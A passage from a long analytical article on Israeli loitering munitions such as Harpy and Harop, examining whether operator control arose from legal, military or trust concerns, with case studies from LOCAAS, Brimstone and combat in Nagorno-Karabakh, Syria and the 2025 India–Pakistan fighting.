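| Mini Harpy (2019) | Both | An operator, or the weapon as an option | 7 to 8 kg | 1 to 2 hours |

IAI moved away from full autonomy with Harop but not across all its products. Seven years after its first known Harop sale, it announced Harpy NG, an autonomous weapon that uses Harop's airframe to fly longer than the original Harpy. Both methods still had customers in 2017, when SIPRI counted six users of Harpy and five of Harop. When IAI announced Mini Harpy, IAI executive Boaz Levy said that the two older systems had sold "thousands of units in Israel and abroad". Harpy is still on sale, and the American company Palladyne AI markets it in the United States under a 2026 agreement.

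This makes it unlikely that IAI added an operator because it thought full autonomy was unlawful or unsellable. If it had thought so, it probably would not have spent two years improving its autonomous weapon. Military demand better explains how IAI divided its product range, since it put an operator in control only where the target may not be emitting radar signals.

Buyers may still have a narrower legal concern. An armed force might accept an autonomous attack on a radar, because few civilian objects resemble one, but refuse to let software choose among trucks. It would then buy the same weapons it would choose on purely technical grounds, so sales alone don't show whether its motive is legal or technical. Export demand may also explain why Mini Harpy makes its autonomous mode optional. IAI can sell the same weapon to armies whose rules of engagement require an operator, which can leave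 that mode off, and to armies that have no such rule.

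## From the 1990s to 2026: legal concerns and reluctance to field weapons without an operator

An order that an operator must approve every attack can have several origins, though writers tend to call them all "legal concerns". The law of armed conflict determines whether an attack is lawful. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders, which a government can tighten or relax from one war to the next without any change in the law. The international debate on autonomous weapons is mostly about rules that do not exist yet. Distrust can also be an obstacle, even without a legal objection. Boulanin and Verbruggen list it separately from law and public pressure, because soldiers may doubt that an autonomous weapon is safe or feel that it threatens their profession.

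The law is older than Harpy and the debate is younger than Harop, so they cannot explain the same things.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which governments adopted in 1977 for wars between states. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains what it requires. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or their property. Proportionality allows an attack on a military target to harm nearby civilians only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker expects. Precautions are practical steps towards both, such as checking what the target is and choosing a weapon, time and angle of attack that reduce the danger to civilians.

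Suppose a missile truck stands outside a furniture shop. The truck is a military objective, so the principle of distinction allows an attack. Whether the attack is proportionate depends on how many people are in the shop and how much the truck matters. If the truck will still be there at night, the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to wait until the shop has closed.

Article 57(2)(b) of the protocol still applies after someone has decided to attack. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A speaker at the Sanremo law institute IIHL (2021) summarised this as a duty to "abort the mission". This duty falls on whoever receives the information, including a soldier following orders.

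Quéguiner gives an example from the Kosovo War in 1999. A pilot had already launched a weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby, so he steered the weapon away and it exploded in the woods. Harpy also attacks radars, but it would have continued its attack for as long as the radar kept transmitting.

Israel, Turkey and India have not joined the protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross listed the duty to cancel as Rule 19. Its wording is slightly weaker than the protocol's, because a party must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, whereas under the protocol the attack "shall be cancelled or suspended". This difference could matter for a weapon that nobody can recall.

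| Country | Joined Additional Protocol I | Dealings with IAI's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | No | Home of the manufacturer |
| Turkey | No | Bought Harpy; Harop order doubtful |
| India | No | Bought Harpy and Harop |
| Britain | 1998 | Considered White Hawk and rejected it |
| Germany | 1991 | Paid to adapt Harop but did not buy it |
| China | 1983 | Bought Harpy |
| South Korea | 1982 | Bought Harpy |
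| Netherlands | 1987 | Buying Harop |

Treaty membership explains little about what these countries bought. China and South Korea were already parties when they bought a weapon that needs no operator, while India, which has never joined, bought the operator-controlled Harop.

### What an abort function adds

Harop's abort function lets an operator call off an attack, as the pilot near the church did. The duty to cancel begins only when something "becomes apparent", and a Harpy crew learns nothing about the target after launch. A Harpy attack can still be lawful, but the crew has to meet its legal obligations before launch by choosing an area and a time in which few civilians are likely to be near a radar. According to Quéguiner, the law does not require a state to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment or buy the most precise weapons on the market.

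Two of Quéguiner's other points cause more problems for Harpy's users. He says an attacker has to update its information about the target if time passes between the decision to attack and the attack. A Harpy may circle for hours, and it has no camera to show anyone the radar site. Quéguiner also argues that a state that owns more precise weapons must use them where practical. Many other lawyers leave the choice of weapon to the commander. If Quéguiner is right, an army that owns both Harpy and Harop might have to send Harop against a radar in a town.

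An operator who can keep a weapon circling also has time to check a doubtful target. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft attacked a convoy in Kosovo that its planners believed to be military. The planners began to doubt this because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to look. After a report from that aircraft of both military and civilian vehicles, NATO called off the operation. A Harop operator could make the same check with the weapon he was about to use, if the picture was good enough. But the planners' doubts came after the first attacks, so an abort function would not have helped the people already hit.

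An abort function does not guarantee that an attack is lawful. The operator has to notice the problem while the datalink still works and the weapon can still pull out of its dive. He may also be unable to judge proportionality from a screen. Quéguiner discusses an army that destroys every bridge over a river. The whole operation may bring a large military advantage, but a pilot who sees only one bridge may think his own attack disproportionate. A Harop operator can count the people around a truck without knowing how much its destruction is worth to his commander. In Quéguiner's view, a soldier who sees something the planners may have missed, such as civilians sheltering under the bridge, must at least pause and ask.

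All this is harder in a hurry. Quéguiner cites Human Rights Watch's finding that in Iraq in 2003, American checks on likely civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets but not for targets that appeared suddenly, which are the kind Harop is designed to attack. Also, an operator can prevent only the attacks that he or his commander wants to prevent, which may be relevant to the bus that Azerbaijan hit with a Harop in 2016.

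None of these rules explicitly requires a person to approve each target. Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis that software might one day carry out as well as a person. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that the law requires commanders to keep some form of control or oversight in most circumstances. Commanders might meet that requirement by limiting the area, time and types of target before launch, as Harpy's crews already do.

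### The campaign against autonomous weapons came too late

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

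By then Harop's design was old. IAI had shown Cutlass with a datalink in 1999 and had been developing a datalinked Harpy with a camera in 2000. MBDA had offered White Hawk to Britain in 2005, seven years before the Human Rights Watch report. A few academics had warned about autonomous weapons before 2012, notably the roboticist Noel Sharkey in 2007, but too late to influence any of these plans. The campaign may have helped IAI sell Harop later, but it did not stop the company from announcing Harpy NG, a new weapon without an operator, in 2016.

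Directive 3000.09 would not have required operator control like Harop's anyway. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording the Defense Department kept in its 2023 revision. They can exercise that judgment before launch. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but they can approve them. An American Harpy would have needed that review and could have passed it.

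The law itself or rules of engagement could have contributed to the move away from full autonomy, because concern about civilian casualties was already changing weapons in the 1990s. In *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), a study for the American think tank CSBA, Barry Watts describes how aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones over Iraq dropped some laser-guided bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive. This let them attack air defences that were otherwise off limits because they were beside mosques and schools.

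But the law was the same when IAI built Harpy, so something else must have changed for it to matter more in 1999 than in 1989. That was probably the type of target, because a list of radar signals does much to satisfy the duty to check a target, and no such list exists for trucks. This is the most plausible legal explanation for Harop, although the military explanation leads to the same design.

### LOCAAS and the fear of a robot running amok

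American experience gives more support to the idea of military reluctance. The US Air Force's LOCAAS (Low Cost Autonomous Attack System) was meant to recognise targets with software, a task Harop leaves to its operator. Each small weapon would search 50 square kilometres with a laser radar, compare the shapes it found with a stored catalogue and attack a match. Three could have covered the area of about 140 square kilometres in which a missile launcher might be ten minutes after firing. Barry Watts reported that the recognition software, which the developers had expected to be the hardest part, had been "surprisingly successful".

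The Air Force still wanted a person involved. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that LOCAAS had become the service's top priority in armament development, but that its future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop" capability. According to CSBA, the Air Force insisted on a datalink so that a person could stop the weapon from "running amok". Barry Watts contrasts LOCAAS as first planned, which nobody could call off, with an ordinary laser-guided bomb. The bomb usually falls for less than 30 seconds, and the crew can call off the attack during that time by switching off the laser.

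The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, tested the new arrangement in Florida on 21 October 2005. A light aircraft launched the weapon, which flew more than 40 nautical miles (74 km) in about 15 minutes. It searched for, identified and reported targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the Air Force's research laboratory supplied the operator. A Lockheed executive quoted in Aerospace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005) said the test had included a "successful redirect of the weapon".

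The project ended in 2007 anyway. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason for the end of LOCAAS and of similar American, British and German projects. Their only citation for the Air Force's reluctance is the page of the CSBA study where Barry Watts discusses LOCAAS. Watts wrote before the cancellation, when he could see only that the Air Force was going to let the project die. He wrote that the core problem "appears to be" the cultural reluctance of senior leaders, and cited the datalink as evidence. He also wondered whether the same worry had led the US Army to drop a related loitering missile, but acknowledged that cost might have contributed.

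If the lack of an operator was the obstacle, the Air Force had removed that obstacle by October 2005. Its leaders may have remained uneasy, or the datalink may have taken away the weapon's main advantage, that one crew could release dozens of them and leave. The rising price is another possible reason. The target was $33,000 per weapon in 1998 dollars, but by late 2005 Lockheed's programme manager expected about $75,000, nearly double after inflation. That estimate assumed an order for 50,000 weapons, which would have cost $3.75 billion.

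Official documents confirm the interest in LOCAAS but don't explain why it ended. The Air Force's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* records that Congress added $3.8 million for the project in the 2002 financial year, and Congress added another $3.5 million the year after. Lockheed's statement on the 2005 test describes what the operator did but not why the Air Force wanted one. A published decision memorandum from 2006 or 2007 would be much better evidence than these sources.

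Fear of a robot running amok is also distrust rather than a legal objection, but the two overlap, because software that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher is both unreliable and a threat to the principle of distinction. At least one officer-level study did not assume that an operator would solve the problem of collateral damage. In it, Kosan examined how the Air Force could attack mobile targets with little such damage, and wrote that existing guided weapons, including those with a person in the loop, had limited ability to reduce it.

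The American military has not objected to every weapon that picks its own target. CNAS (2021), another American think tank, counts eight decades of weapons with autonomous functions. Among them is a missile designed to release six submunitions, each able to search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. A commander first chose a concentrated group of vehicles, and each submunition chose a target only within that group. Whatever the law, there is good reason to be more nervous about LOCAAS, which would have searched an area roughly 7 km across where the commander might not know what vehicles were present.

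### Why Britain put a laser seeker on Brimstone

Britain gave crews more control over a missile that was already in service. The original Brimstone, designed to attack massed Soviet tanks, found its own targets with a small radar, so the crew could fire it and turn away. According to CSIS, an American think tank that keeps a missile database, it entered service in March 2005, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force (RAF) issued an urgent request for a laser seeker. With this seeker, the missile would steer towards the reflection of a laser that the crew pointed at the target, so the crew could redirect the missile by moving the laser. The RAF first used the missile in operations in 2009, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*.

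Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* attributes the change to new rules of engagement, which required a person to watch each attack until impact and so made the radar-guided missile unusable in Afghanistan and Iraq. It explains that a school bus full of children looks much the same to the radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents.

The article cites no order or official, and the comparison is slightly oversimplified. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Brimstone's radar can reject buses, cars and buildings when the crew has set it to look for armoured vehicles. The difficulty in Afghanistan was probably that the enemy had no tanks. A radar programmed to attack pickup trucks could not distinguish an insurgent's truck from a farmer's, and neither could any other sensor without someone who knew what the driver had been doing.

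British officials' statements at the time were vaguer. In June 2008 the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, said the new seeker would give "more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". The Ministry of Defence told Flight International that it aimed to make existing weapons "more suitable for the environment they're operating in". The magazine's reporter, not the ministry, added that a person in the loop would reduce targeting errors and collateral damage. *Brimstone* (2018), a sales document from the manufacturer, MBDA, does, however, offer an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". This shows what MBDA thought its customers needed ten years later, but Britain does not publish the rules themselves.

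These statements make it likely that rules of engagement contributed. They also fit the reasons the auditors recorded for putting an operator in control of Fire Shadow. But Britain kept the autonomous mode. During the Libyan war in 2011, NATO found a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha. RAF aircraft fired about two dozen Brimstones at them in one salvo, and each missile used its radar to find a separate target. The crews saw seven or eight vehicles on fire afterwards.

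Britain relied on Brimstone's radar to find targets among massed armour in the desert, a situation close to what the missile's designers had imagined, but used a human operator to pick out a single truck in an Afghan village.

Rules of engagement do not always result in a weapon having an operator, either. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile can recognise types of ship and has settings for the zones where it may fly and attack. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its users can reprogram these settings to suit different rules.

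### "Avoiding collateral damage"

Since at least 2009, IAI has advertised Harop's abort function as a way to avoid collateral damage. This is the closest IAI has come to stating a legal motive, but the claim is marketing for a finished weapon, so it is poor evidence of why the company chose the design a decade earlier.

The phrase "low collateral damage" is also standard in the arms trade. MBDA's sales document for Brimstone lists it alongside accuracy and the number of missiles an aircraft can carry, all of which are practical advantages for a buyer. A government that expects journalists to film the results of an attack may want to spare bystanders for reasons of law, conscience or publicity, and the seller does not need to know which.

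Smaller warheads are a comparable case. CSBA attributes the trend towards lighter bombs partly to concern over collateral damage and partly to storage space, since an aircraft or ship can carry more small bombs than large ones. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise such a bomb as humane even if the customer had asked for it because of the size of a weapons bay. IAI could equally well have given Harop an operator to find targets that weren't emitting radar signals, and then noticed that the operator could also avoid hitting civilians.

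Israel had legal and political reasons to want an operator-controlled weapon. In July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-tonne bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him and more than a dozen civilians. In December 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court held, in a ruling on the killing of suspected militants, that customary rules on proportionality bind Israel even though it has not joined Additional Protocol I. IAI had planned to add a camera and a datalink before either event, so they could have increased Israeli interest in Harop but could not have started the project. No public Israeli ruling, military manual or ministry statement connects Harop's use of an operator with the law.

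### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring an operator to approve each attack may give him less control than it appears to. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, examine 24 loitering munitions and their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as having a human in the loop, but Bode and Watts argue that the operator often authorises an attack on a target the system has already designated. As software takes over more of the search, the operator understands less about the situation and has less to base a judgement on, so his control may become "more nominal than meaningful".

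Their argument applies to Harop only if its software picks out targets. IAI's 2025 brochure suggests that it does but does not establish this. In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the weapons they catalogued.

An attentive operator with useful information still catches mistakes, even when software chooses every vehicle he looks at. Suppose the software marks 100 vehicles as missile trucks, but 20 are really fuel tankers or lorries. An operator who recognises three quarters of these mistakes lets five through, compared with all 20 if he approved everything.

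How many of the software's mistakes an operator recognises depends on what information he has that the software lacks. If he has only the infrared picture that the software misidentified, he will probably make the same mistake. The aircrews who hunted Scud launchers in 1991 chose their targets themselves and still attacked tanker trucks. An operator is much more likely to recognise a mistake if he has watched the vehicle leave a fuel depot or can ask the crew of a second aircraft. The same is true if he has a minute to decide instead of five seconds and his commander does not count refusals against him.

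Bode and Watts recommend that states keep "real-time, direct human assessment" of each targeting decision and limit how long and over how large an area loitering munitions may search. They also want to keep those that act autonomously out of populated areas and restrict them to targets that are military by nature. Under these rules, Harpy could still attack an air-defence radar in open country, but its users would have to limit its patrols. Harop would need little change if its operator really does assess each target.

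### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Bode and Watts want a binding treaty, but none specifically on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026. The group of government experts under the UN weapons convention, which began work in 2017, decides by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. The group's mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it.

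The countries most closely connected with Harop have not led the campaign for new rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2023, India voted against a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about such weapons, and Israel and Turkey abstained.

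## 2016 to 2025: what trials and combat have shown about operator control

Armed forces used Harop in at least three rounds of fighting between 2016 and 2025. There is little good evidence of whether operators chose the targets and called off doubtful attacks, as IAI has advertised since 2009. Most accounts come from IAI or from governments at war.

### The demonstrations of 2015

In June 2015, just before the Paris Air Show, IAI announced that it had flown Harop in Israel for a foreign customer, after exercises for other customers in the months before. According to DefenceTalk (2015), the weapon circled for several hours before diving directly at its target "with maximum precision". Shephard Media's *Paris Air Show* lists the abilities demonstrated as altitude, observation, loitering, manoeuvring and target destruction.

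IAI does not seem to have published the miss distance, the number of flights or the distance between the weapon and its operator. It described the abort function as a feature of the control shelter but did not say that anyone had used it during the flights.

Harop's demonstrations are fair evidence that it can wait for hours and still hit a target, but almost none of how well an operator judges what he sees. IAI could have measured that by parking ten missile trucks and ten fuel tankers on a range and counting how many of each the operator attacked. The customer may well have asked for such a test, but it had no reason to publish the results.

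### Six claimed hits in Nagorno-Karabakh

Harop's first reported use in combat was in the fighting of 2 to 5 April 2016 between Azerbaijan and Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region of Azerbaijan with a mainly Armenian population. SIPRI lists six Armenian targets that Azerbaijan hit with it and says Azerbaijani forces "reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode". Its only source for this is an article on the website Azeri Defense. Garibov (2016), in *Karabakh*, relies on the same website for the six hits and notes that Azerbaijani officials had not confirmed them. His list has an assembly point for soldiers where SIPRI's has a bus, so these may be the same target.

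| Claimed target | Could Harpy have attacked it? |
|---|---|
| 2S3 Akatsiya self-propelled howitzer | No, it sends out no radar signal |
| Air defence units | Only a radar that was transmitting |
| Assembly point for soldiers | No |
| Bus carrying volunteers | No |
| Runway at a military airbase | No |

If the list is accurate, it is better evidence of operator control than SIPRI's claim, which is qualified with "reportedly". Neither a radar-homing seeker nor the software of 2016 was likely to pick out a howitzer or a bus, so a person probably selected them on the video. The runway is weaker evidence because it doesn't move, so a crew could have programmed its coordinates before launch. A warhead of about 15 kg would also leave only a small crater in a runway, so the operator may have been aiming at something parked there.

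The number of hits is weak evidence of reliability. Azerbaijan has not disclosed how many Harops it launched, and six hits from six launches would indicate much higher reliability than six from 20. Even six out of six would be a small sample, because a weapon that succeeds only 61 per cent of the time would still succeed in all six launches about one time in 20.

One video filmed from the ground appears to show a Harop. *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (Peck, 2016) describes the weapon diving and disappearing behind a hill before a loud explosion. The video supports the claim that Azerbaijan used Harop, but it does not show the target or indicate who chose it.

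### What an operator could have known about the bus

Armenian accounts of the attack on the bus changed quickly. Armenpress' *Azerbaijan shells the bus of Sisian volunteers*, dated 4 April, says the defence ministry's spokesman, Artsrun Hovhannisyan, blamed artillery and reported five victims. *At least 5 volunteers killed as Azeri drone hits Armenian bus*, from the news site PanARMENIAN.Net, says he blamed a combat drone. *Azeris Attack Bus Carrying Combat Volunteers, Killing 7* (2016), from the Armenian-American advocacy group ANCA, says he blamed a rocket fired from a drone, and it gives the number of dead as seven. According to Watts and Bode, he also told a Russian news agency that the weapon was a Harop. Garibov reports that an eighth victim died in hospital on 21 April.

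Harop carries no rockets, so if that version is right, Azerbaijan used something else. But a Harop is the most likely explanation, because people near the explosion could easily have mistaken a diving Harop for a rocket or a shell, and the Azerbaijani claims that SIPRI repeats also include the bus.

If an operator had the bus on his screen, he could see that it was a bus but not who was inside. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covered 300 m, a 12 m bus would be about 77 pixels long, and a person standing beside it would be about three pixels wide. The picture would improve as Harop approached, but the roof would still hide the passengers, so the operator could not tell whether they were armed volunteers, villagers or journalists.

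Azerbaijan could lawfully attack the passengers on the road, as well as at the front, if they had already joined an armed force, but probably not if they were civilians on their way to enlist. The dead included the heads of two communities, Darbas and Akhlatyan, so even someone with a passenger list might have found it hard to tell which they were. The duty to take precautions would have required the attackers to do what they feasibly could to find out. They might have had evidence such as an intercepted phone call, or film from another drone of men with rifles boarding the bus in Sisian.

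An operator who knew all this and wanted to kill the volunteers would have had no reason to abort, and the system would have worked as IAI designed it. An operator who thought he was looking at an empty bus, or at a different bus, would have made a serious mistake, but the strike would have had the same result.

Harpy might have accidentally hit vehicles beside a radar. Harop's camera let Azerbaijan's operators spare such vehicles, but also attack others that Harpy would have ignored.

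### The Syrian air-defence vehicle of May 2018

Some accounts credit Harop with destroying a Syrian SA-22 on 10 May 2018. The SA-22, which Russia calls Pantsir-S1, is a truck that carries anti-aircraft missiles, guns and a radar. Israel does seem to have hit one, but probably with a different weapon.

The Israeli military published about ten seconds of video from the weapon's camera. DFRLab's *#BreakingSyria* (2018) matched the runway and taxiways in the video to Mezzeh military airport in Damascus, and found that the impact site had darkened between satellite images of 4 and 10 May. The video shows three soldiers standing next to the targeted vehicle, and one runs towards it seconds before the impact.

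DFRLab, citing the Israeli military, identifies the weapon as Spike NLOS, a long-range anti-tank missile. The Aviationist's *The Israeli Air Force Has Just Released A Video Of A Pantsir-S1* (2018) favours Delilah, an air-launched Israeli cruise missile that can loiter, because of the aircraft reportedly involved, the missile's range and similar footage. The defence blog Corporal Frisk's *Pantsir taken out* (2018) found that accounts supporting the Syrian government often named Harop. All three weapons have warheads small enough to fit the damage, but the blogger thought the markings on the video looked most like Delilah's. This evidence for Delilah is modest, but there is no comparable evidence for Harop.

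The strike is still relevant because Delilah gives its operator much the same role. According to an Israeli Air Force description reprinted by The Aviationist, a navigator in the launching aircraft watches the missile's video and can press a button to send it back to circling. The air force says a navigator might do this because civilians are near the target, the target has moved, or another weapon has already destroyed it. So an Israeli user, and not only a manufacturer, valued an abort function both for sparing civilians and for saving missiles. A navigator adds that training takes a few months and that some trainees fail, which suggests that the operator's skill also matters.

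Russian commentators argued that the SA-22 was not working. Aytech Bizhev, a former deputy commander of the Russian Air Force, said it must have been switched off or out of ammunition, because a working one would never have let the missile reach it. DFRLab doubted this, since Israeli and Iranian forces were already exchanging fire and a crew would presumably have kept its vehicle loaded. DFRLab also reported that an SA-22 needs three to five minutes to become ready.

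The blogger Corporal Frisk found mixed evidence in the video about whether the vehicle was operational. The radar was raised, and a crew preparing to drive away would have laid it flat. But the guns and missiles pointed backwards, as they do for transport. Frisk thought the vehicle was probably not operational, but that it was not a decoy, because nobody would run towards a decoy under attack.

The video does not show whether Harpy could also have attacked the vehicle, because a raised radar may not be transmitting and a camera cannot record radio signals. The three men were presumably the vehicle's crew, so an operator who noticed them had no obvious reason to abort.

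### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and Pakistan in 2025

Azerbaijan used Harop again in its larger war with Armenia in autumn 2020, this time to destroy air-defence systems, according to Watts and Bode. They cite Hikmet Hajiyev, an Azerbaijani foreign policy adviser, as saying it was very effective, but he was praising his own side's weapon. They do not report which mode Azerbaijan used, or how many Harops Armenian forces shot down or jammed. Air defences are also the least helpful targets for identifying the mode, because either a radar-homing seeker or an operator using the camera could find a transmitting radar. Even film from Harop's own camera would show only that the datalink was working, not that a person had approved the attack.

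It is unclear which loitering munitions India used in its fighting with Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025. Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), an Indian government release, claims that loitering munitions destroyed radars and missile systems, but names no model. Pakistan called the drones Harops. Nautiyal (2025), in *India’s Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan*, instead names Harpy and describes its autonomous radar homing. Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* names both, and suggests that India probably also sent target drones as decoys. If India used both Harop and Harpy, only some of its loitering munitions had operators. Wreckage might not show at first glance which weapon was used, because Harpy NG has Harop's airframe. Pakistan's military claimed on 8 May to have downed 25 Harops, according to Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan Armed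 Forces shoot down 25 India’s Israeli-made Harop drones* (2025), and raised the figure to 29 the same day, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India* (2025). It said it had used electronic jamming as well as gunfire or missiles. Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* reports a Pakistani claim of 48 more drones by the middle of 9 May, but cautions that it is hard to tell how many Pakistan shot down or jammed and how many broke down or ran out of fuel.

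Ahmad (2026), a researcher at a think tank in Islamabad, writes that India launched 78 drones in the first two days. This figure appears to be the sum of Pakistan's own claims (29 plus 48, plus the one it admitted had got through to Lahore), not a separate count of Indian launches. He also writes that the defenders held their fire to avoid revealing their positions, set out decoy radars, and waited for the drones to run down before shooting at them with guns.

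Decoy radars are most useful against Harpy, while datalink jamming can only affect weapons that have a datalink, such as Harop. Ahmad reports a widespread belief that Pakistan used a system called Spider to jam communications and disrupt flight paths. If the jamming worked against Harop, some operators lost contact with their weapons in flight.

This makes one Pakistani claim hard to judge. A military spokesman said that a Harop had killed one civilian and injured another at Miano, according to Overt Defense's *Pakistan Claims Shootdowns Of 25 Indian Drones* (2025). An operator may have chosen the wrong target, but the Harop could also have exploded there without the operator having any say, either because it was jammed and came down by itself or because gunfire brought it down with its warhead intact.

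### Attacks that operators called off

None of these accounts describes a Harop operator aborting an attack in combat. Operators may abort often without it being reported, because an aborted attack leaves very little evidence. A hit leaves wreckage, victims and sometimes a video that one side wants to publish. After an abort, the Harop hits something else or destroys itself, and people on the ground may never learn that it was diving at them.

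If operators in one war began 100 attacks and aborted 20 because they saw civilians, outsiders might see half a dozen videos of successful hits, just as they would if the operators had aborted none. NATO's decision to suspend its attacks on the Kosovo convoy in 1999 became public largely because the earlier attacks had killed civilians and NATO had to explain them.

The orders behind an attack are just as hard to observe. Watts and Bode warn that they do not know the rules of engagement for the weapons they catalogue. Video of a Harop attack would look the same whether the operator needed a commander's permission for every dive or was allowed to attack any military vehicle he found.

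No control shelter log with video from a Harop combat mission appears to be public. Such a log would be the best evidence of operator control, because it could record when the target first appeared, how long the operator looked at it before selecting it, when he lost the datalink and whether he tried to abort.

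## 2012 to 2026: how later loitering munitions divide the work between operator and machine

By about 2012, American troops in Afghanistan had a loitering munition that one soldier could carry. It came from the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System, a programme the US Army had begun in 2008. The American company AeroVironment won most of the orders with its Switchblade 300. Bode and Watts say special forces reportedly also used it in Iraq and Syria.

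Switchblade's operator has much the same job as Harop's. Steve Gitlin, an AeroVironment executive, said in 2020 that the operator indicates what he wants the camera to look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. When he designates a target, Switchblade tracks it even if it moves. He can also abort the attack, which AeroVironment calls a "wave-off".

No known source connects the US Army's programme with Cutlass or Harop, although the Americans could have borrowed the idea, since IAI had shown Cutlass in 1999 and FlightGlobal was describing Harop by February 2008. The designs also began with different needs. IAI started with a truck-launched radar hunter, whereas the US Army wanted infantry to be able to hit a person or a light vehicle nearby without calling for an aircraft.

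Switchblade probably resembles Harop because its designers faced the same problem: their targets emitted no radar signal, and software could not yet reliably recognise them in camera images. This supports the military explanation for Harop's operator, but not decisively, because American troops in Afghanistan also worked under restrictive rules of engagement, and an operator who can wave off an attack makes those rules easier to follow.

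Hero, a family of weapons from the Israeli company UVision, is a more likely descendant of Harop. UVision's engineers must have known about Harop, but that is not evidence that they copied it. The company advertises the Hero-30, which fits in a backpack, for attacks on people, and the larger Hero-120 for attacks on tanks and other vehicles, including in populated areas. An operator searches for the target and decides when to attack, according to Israel National News' *Israel's loitering munition waits to strike, now with a NATO connection* (2026).

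### What manufacturers advertise for 24 weapons

To find out how common this arrangement is, Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from ten countries for their 2023 study, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. They chose weapons from established manufacturers and from newer ones in countries such as Turkey and Poland, weapons that had seen combat, and a few that never entered service, such as Britain's Fire Shadow. They drew on brochures, government statements, press reports and social media, giving priority to material from manufacturers and defence ministries where possible.

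All 24 weapons seem to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and more than half reportedly have an abort function. At least eight, including Switchblade 300, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian KUB-BLA, seem to have software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for two of the weapons, Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3.

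From this they infer that the weapons have a "latent capability" to select and attack targets without a person, even if their users never switch it on. The evidence for that is thin, because recognition software may only draw a box around a vehicle for the operator to inspect, and manufacturers use the word "autonomous" loosely. The Israeli company Elbit, for example, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" in the same sentence that describes attacks on "operator-designated targets". The sample is also not random, so eight out of 24 can't be used to estimate how common the software is worldwide.

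The study's firmer finding is that 14 of the 24 weapons can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, whereas Harpy attacks radars. Harpy's library of radar signals has no equivalent for people, since a soldier and a farmer can look alike from above. The case for keeping an operator is therefore stronger for these small weapons than it was for Harop.

### Chien Hsiang, a radar hunter with cameras

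Taiwan began with Harpy's method in Chien Hsiang, which its state weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, first displayed in 2017. Wong (2019) reported on the production-ready version and compared its airframe with Harpy's, but the institute calls the likeness coincidental. Watts and Bode give Chien Hsiang a range of 1,000 km and an endurance of five hours, and report that Taiwan planned to have 104 by 2025.

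Like Harpy, Chien Hsiang searches for radar signals that match a programmed list and goes back to circling if the radar switches off. The institute's officials say it can then fly more than 500 km further in case the radar transmits again. At Harpy's speed, flying 500 km would take about 2.7 hours.

Sources disagree about whether Chien Hsiang has cameras. Watts and Bode's catalogue lists both cameras and a radar seeker, but their study, published a month later, says it has no electro-optical sensor. The two may describe different versions. TWZ's *Rare look at Taiwan's Chien Hsiang kamikaze drone in action* describes what may be fixed cameras under the body of some versions, and a movable camera turret in the nose of another. A fixed camera could help confirm a hit if the weapon had a radio connection. The turret could let an operator hunt for vehicles and groups of soldiers.

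According to TWZ, the turret version of the Taiwanese weapon might also keep some form of radar homing. If it does, IAI is wrong to advertise Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both kinds of seeker. That would hardly affect the argument about Harop, because IAI is much less likely to be wrong about its own weapons than about a Taiwanese one.

TWZ infers all these uses from the hardware. An operator could approve or stop an attack only if the turret version also has a datalink, and only within that link's range. Still, Taiwan seems to have followed IAI's path from Harpy towards Harop about 15 years later, and the obvious reason is again to attack targets that emit no signal.

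### Kargu-2 and the UN report on Libya

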